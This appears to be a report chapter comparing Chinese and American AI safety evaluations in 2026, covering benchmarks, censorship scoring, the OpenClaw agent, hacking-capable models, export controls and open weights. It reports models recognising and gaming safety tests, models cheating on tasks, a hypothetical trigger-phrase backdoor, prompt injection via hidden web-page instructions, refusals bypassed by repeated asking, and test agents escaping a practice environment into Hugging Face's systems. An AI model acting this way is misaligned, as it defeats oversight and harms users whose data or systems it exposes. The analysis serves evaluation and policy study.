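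The numbers show less bias than the announcement. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results. In 2025 it reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival on five of seven benchmarks. It also published results showing that GLM-5.2 did well in hijacking tests.

Developers also have an interest in the results. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's figure of eight months relies partly on private tests. A model can do well on a public test because its developer trained it on similar questions, or because the answers were in its training data. Private tests avoid this problem, but DeepSeek cannot check whether CAISI's questions were fair.

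The Shanghai AI Laboratory competes with several of the companies it tests, and neither edition of its risk analysis includes its own InternLM models. Leaving them out avoids the awkwardness of grading itself, but it also means the analysis doesn't let outsiders compare the laboratory's models with those it judges by the 45° law, which the laboratory proposed. The second edition also includes no DeepSeek model, although DeepSeek was then among China's best-known developers.

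Results deserve more trust when they go against the tester's interests. A Chinese organisation has little to gain at home from reporting that American models are safer, yet Concordia gave the GPT and Claude families risk indices that were low and stable. Zeng Yi's group in Beijing (Tong and colleagues) also found Anthropic's models the safest overall. These findings and CAISI's results make it very likely that the best American safeguards are stronger than most Chinese ones. They do not support a ranking by country, since Concordia also found sharply rising risks in the models of xAI, another American company.

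Private companies have also begun to publish comparisons. The American security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It tests the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models by measuring the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In another test, 20 models did 25 ordinary tasks in which they could cheat. Two American models cheated most, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection.

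### Political answers as a test score

CAISI treats political censorship as a flaw, while Chinese regulators require some of the same behaviour. For example, an answer about Taiwan that counts against a model in CAISI's evaluation could help it pass the CAC's filing process. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

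CAISI measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in different languages. The model agreed about 26% of the time in Chinese, about the same as DeepSeek's most censored model, but only 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in English would therefore have revealed little censorship. CAISI had also added questions since September, so the scores cannot be used to tell whether Chinese models became more or less censored over those months.

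The Shanghai framework and Concordia's index avoid the dispute by leaving out political content. This makes their results easier to compare with foreign ones, but neither tests whether a model will give a straight answer about a topic such as Xinjiang. Of the laboratory's seven areas, persuasion is the closest to political content, but it covers how well a model changes minds on any subject.

CAISI rightly reports political answers separately from jailbreaks and hijacking, but the summary of its DeepSeek evaluation grouped security and censorship together as possible risks to developers, consumers and national security. A combined verdict doesn't help a hospital decide whether an agent will leak patients' records, and a newspaper might care more about the censorship.

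In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued that Chinese models can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is true in principle, since a developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appeared, and a tester who never used the phrase would see nothing wrong. But the same is true of any model whose training outsiders did not watch, including closed American models. Investigators can at least study the parameters of an open-weight model for as long as they like.

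### Models that recognise a test

All these results are a guide to ordinary use only if models behave the same way in tests, which is becoming less safe to assume. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that a research laboratory found Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost never recognising a safety test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. In its reasoning about one scenario, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that the scenario was probably fictional.

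A model may correctly identify a scenario as artificial and still give the answer it would have given anyway. The danger is that it refuses a harmful request because the request looks like a test, then complies when a customer asks. This would raise its safety score without making it safer in use.

Models' ability to recognize tests complicates comparisons over time. The DeepSeek models that did poorly in September 2025 probably seldom recognized tests, so their results may be fairly accurate. Newer Chinese models score better but are also better at recognizing tests. No published result shows that this explains GLM-5.2's improvement, and its resistance to hijacking looks like a real gain. A tester could check by giving the model the same request in an obviously artificial setting and in one copied from real work, then comparing how often it refuses. Reading the model's reasoning would also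 help, but only when the reasoning mentions a possible test, as V4 Pro's did.

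## Four cases from 2026

In 2026, Chinese officials and companies had to deal with an AI agent that could leak its users' files, and with a series of models that were rapidly getting better at hacking. Officials responded to the agent within weeks. The models led to a longer debate about whether developers should publish the weights (trained parameters) of systems that can help people break into computers. In October, the government proposed export controls that would cover some of these models.

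### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent that connects a language model to a person's computer, where it can read email, open files and run programs. It spread quickly through China early in the year. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions, Concordia AI reports. In mid-March CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned that a web page could contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into leaking data, that some plug-ins were malicious, and that the agent could misunderstand what its user wanted.

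A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". (OpenClaw's logo is a lobster, and Chinese users talk of "raising" one.) The ministry added a more political concern, that OpenClaw could help spread misinformation. A topic about the manual drew over a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a newspaper report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times.

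The agencies then moved from warnings to instructions. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud companies and developers. TC260, the standards committee, drafted a guide that covers the steps from choosing a cloud service to uninstalling the software. The AI Industry Alliance, which manages the companies' safety pledges, collected good practice from cloud companies and ran security tests. Cloud companies are a sensible place to start because someone who rents a ready-made OpenClaw server will probably keep its default settings. One company can therefore protect thousands of people, even if they never read a manual.

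The response was quick and fairly well organised, but most of it was advice. CAICT's tests in the first quarter covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many still struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

OpenClaw was also an easy case for the Chinese system. Apart from the misunderstood instructions, its faults resembled those CNCERT regularly deals with in other insecure software. CNCERT's handling of them is weak evidence of how officials would respond to a model that resisted its developers or helped somebody grow a virus.

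### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later review of the evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The review found it unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

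Geopolitechs wrote in May that only Anthropic's researchers, a few trusted partners and vetted security specialists could use Mythos. The partners could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed, so Anthropic could not publish the details.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Three days later the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using either model, as RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports. In late June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release them, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

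Some Chinese observers had already told Geopolitechs that once the United States has a strategic technology, it tries to keep others from getting it. An order based on users' nationality fits that suspicion better than one based on their intended use of the model.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before WAIC opened, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Scientific American reported that within days of the release, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model instead.

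Most of the reaction in Washington was about competition. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* describes a fear that the rest of the world would build its AI products on Chinese models because no American company offered an equally good open model. The White House reportedly considered an executive order on open-source AI. Cheung and Wang report that others discussed banning open-weight models by country of origin, or labelling them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it competes directly with K3.

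The main safety concern was cyberattacks. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published test results showing that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting them. Moonshot released the weights four days later, on schedule. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, thought this reasonable because even Moonshot said K3 was not at the frontier. He expected Chinese companies to stop publishing their best weights once their models became dangerous, probably within six months.

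Three months later Moonshot chose a compromise. On 24 October it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more capable model with reduced hacking ability, and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Reuters). The company had removed cybersecurity material from the training data and practice tasks. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these cuts, according to InternetUA's summary of the Reuters report.

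This method suits an open-weight model because someone who downloads the weights can often remove trained refusals easily, but has to teach the model anything it never learned. The effect was modest, though, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would push the absolute limit of cyber capability further. If that limit means the best model already available, it will rise whenever a competitor releases something stronger.

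The announcement came eight days after the government proposed its export controls, which cover hacking tools. Moonshot may have acted out of caution or to stay on good terms with the regulators. It must have started filtering the data before the draft appeared, but companies had known since July that restrictions were likely.

### GLM-5.3

Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks. It had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But GLM-5.3 also became much better at turning flaws into working attacks. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The card gives these scores:

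| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Building attacks on Chrome's software (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| Attacks completed in six hours, out of 869 tasks (ExploitGym) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

All five models found flaws about equally well, but the American models remained far better at exploiting them. A headline that a Chinese model "rivals" Mythos can therefore be true only of finding flaws. The Fable 5 column may also overstate the abilities of the model the public can buy, because DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores to the restricted Mythos 5.

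Z.ai delayed only the release of the weights. Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service, where the company screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. Selected security partners tested it in controlled environments. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

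Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). That clause would cover Amazon but not a small hosting company, and it would not stop criminals from using the model.

Two weeks gave Z.ai time to test and improve the model's refusals but gave defenders little time to repair software. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most web servers. The model card contains neither the results of the safety evaluation nor a description of what result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

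| Model | What the developer held back | For how long | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Public access | Never released for general use | Anthropic can cut off a user |
| Claude Fable 5 | The weights, and full ability on some requests | As long as Anthropic chooses | Anthropic can monitor use and change the safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | The weights | 11 days | None over downloaded copies |
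| GLM-5.3 | The weights | Two weeks | None over downloaded copies |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Training data on cybersecurity | Until somebody retrains the model | None over downloaded copies |

Anthropic's restrictions were much stronger, but they do not prove that it cares more about safety than Moonshot or Z.ai. Anthropic makes its money by selling access, so keeping the weights secret also protects its business, whereas Moonshot could not even serve its own subscribers. The models also differed, and neither Chinese company has yet had to decide what to do with one as good at exploiting flaws as Mythos.

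### The October export controls

Officials had discussed export restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu by early July, Reuters reported. They also considered making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law and limiting the funding of AI start-ups.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 more technologies and restrict exports of another 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) lists top-ranked foundation models, agents, chip design and large computing clusters among them. The draft would also ban exports of technology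 for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company runs a restricted model on servers abroad, but not when foreigners use it over the internet. For example, a Brazilian bank could still send questions to a model in Hangzhou, but the Chinese developer might need permission to put that model on the bank's own servers.

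The proposal did not stop open releases. While the final catalogue was pending, companies had to register certain exports in advance. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration for open release and overseas licensing. Concordia AI described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

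Officials described the revision as routine management of technology trade, not aimed at any particular country. Most of the draft looks like protection of valuable technology. Solar manufacturing has nothing to do with AI safety, and a computing cluster cannot carry out a cyberattack by itself. A model's rank is a better measure of its commercial value than of its danger, since a lower-ranked model could be better at hacking. The July discussions about theft and funding also fit this interpretation.

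The entries on malicious code and software flaws, by contrast, address a real security concern. According to InternetUA's summary, the document warns that attackers could use these technologies against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core state systems. China would suffer from such attacks too. The exemption for online access is compatible with either motive, because the developer keeps its trade secrets and can block users who misbehave.

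The draft is best understood as a technology-protection measure with a smaller cybersecurity component. A regulator mainly concerned with misuse would probably also restrict releases inside China, since a hacker in Shenzhen can do as much damage as one abroad, and would consider what a model can do before where the buyer lives. Officials could use registration to ask for safety tests, and the draft's value for safety will depend largely on whether they do.

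### The dispute over open weights

Open weights have practical advantages over closed services. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer cannot withdraw or change that copy without warning. Outside researchers can study the model's inner workings, and UK AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research.

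Open models can also help defenders. In July, OpenAI's test agents escaped from a practice environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Z.ai made a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield", and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

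A developer that runs its own service can catch misuse after release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. A developer cannot catch misuse of copies that run on other people's computers. UK AISI calls the resulting risk "persistent and irreversible". The safeguards inside a model may also be weak. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a hacking task, UK AISI's testers got around the refusal by asking a few more times.

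Delay has some value because defenders could use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before open models catch up. In UK AISI's tests, open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in response to GLM-5.3 that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

Each side can point to an incident, but a single incident cannot show whether open weights do more harm than good. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who chose DeepSeek because other companies' safety controls had blocked him. The AI's autonomous attacks failed at login barriers, and he then broke in by ordinary methods. He might have done so without any AI, just as Hugging Face might have found another way to investigate its break-in. Nobody has a reliable count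 of the attacks or repairs that open models have made possible, and researchers would need both to settle the question.

Chinese supporters of open weights stress independence as well as openness. Gu Lingyun, a scholar at Peking University, calls open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". Government offices, banks and the army can run a downloaded model on secret data without fear that its owner will cut them off. The American order of 12 June made that fear look reasonable. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to leading models. Zhipu's Li Zixuan says American customers don't trust a Chinese company's online service, so the company has to publish its weights to enter the market.

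A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little for China's security, because few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and the United States already has better ones. This argument is good against fears of a vast automated campaign but weak against fears of smaller attacks. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the Claude models it tested. DeepSeek's model usually did not get far, but a criminal could afford many attempts.

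Other Chinese scholars want limits on open models, and Gu himself worries that nobody can recall published weights or trace them after others have modified them. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that this could change quickly if capabilities jump. They propose a permanent centre to assess the risks. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control: a simple filing for basic models, a security assessment for frontier ones, and in principle no open release of technology vital to national security.

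Huang Li, whose research is state-funded, goes further. She would ban publishing any model that could help make biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters could be used to find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, her rule would have kept GLM-5.3 closed. It would also have kept the model from the small software projects Z.ai wanted to help, unless the company scanned their code itself.

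The government evidently did not consider any of the 2026 releases dangerous enough to block. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests several reasons. Officials are probably confident that surveillance would catch dissidents who used an open model to organise. They may think developers can reduce biological risks by filtering training data. Chinese experts also told Webster that American companies are about six months ahead, so they will probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to stop a Chinese release.

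This last argument depends on Chinese officials hearing about the danger and recognising it in a Chinese model before its developer publishes the weights. GLM-5.3's hacking ability surprised the people who trained it, and they published the weights two weeks after announcing the model.
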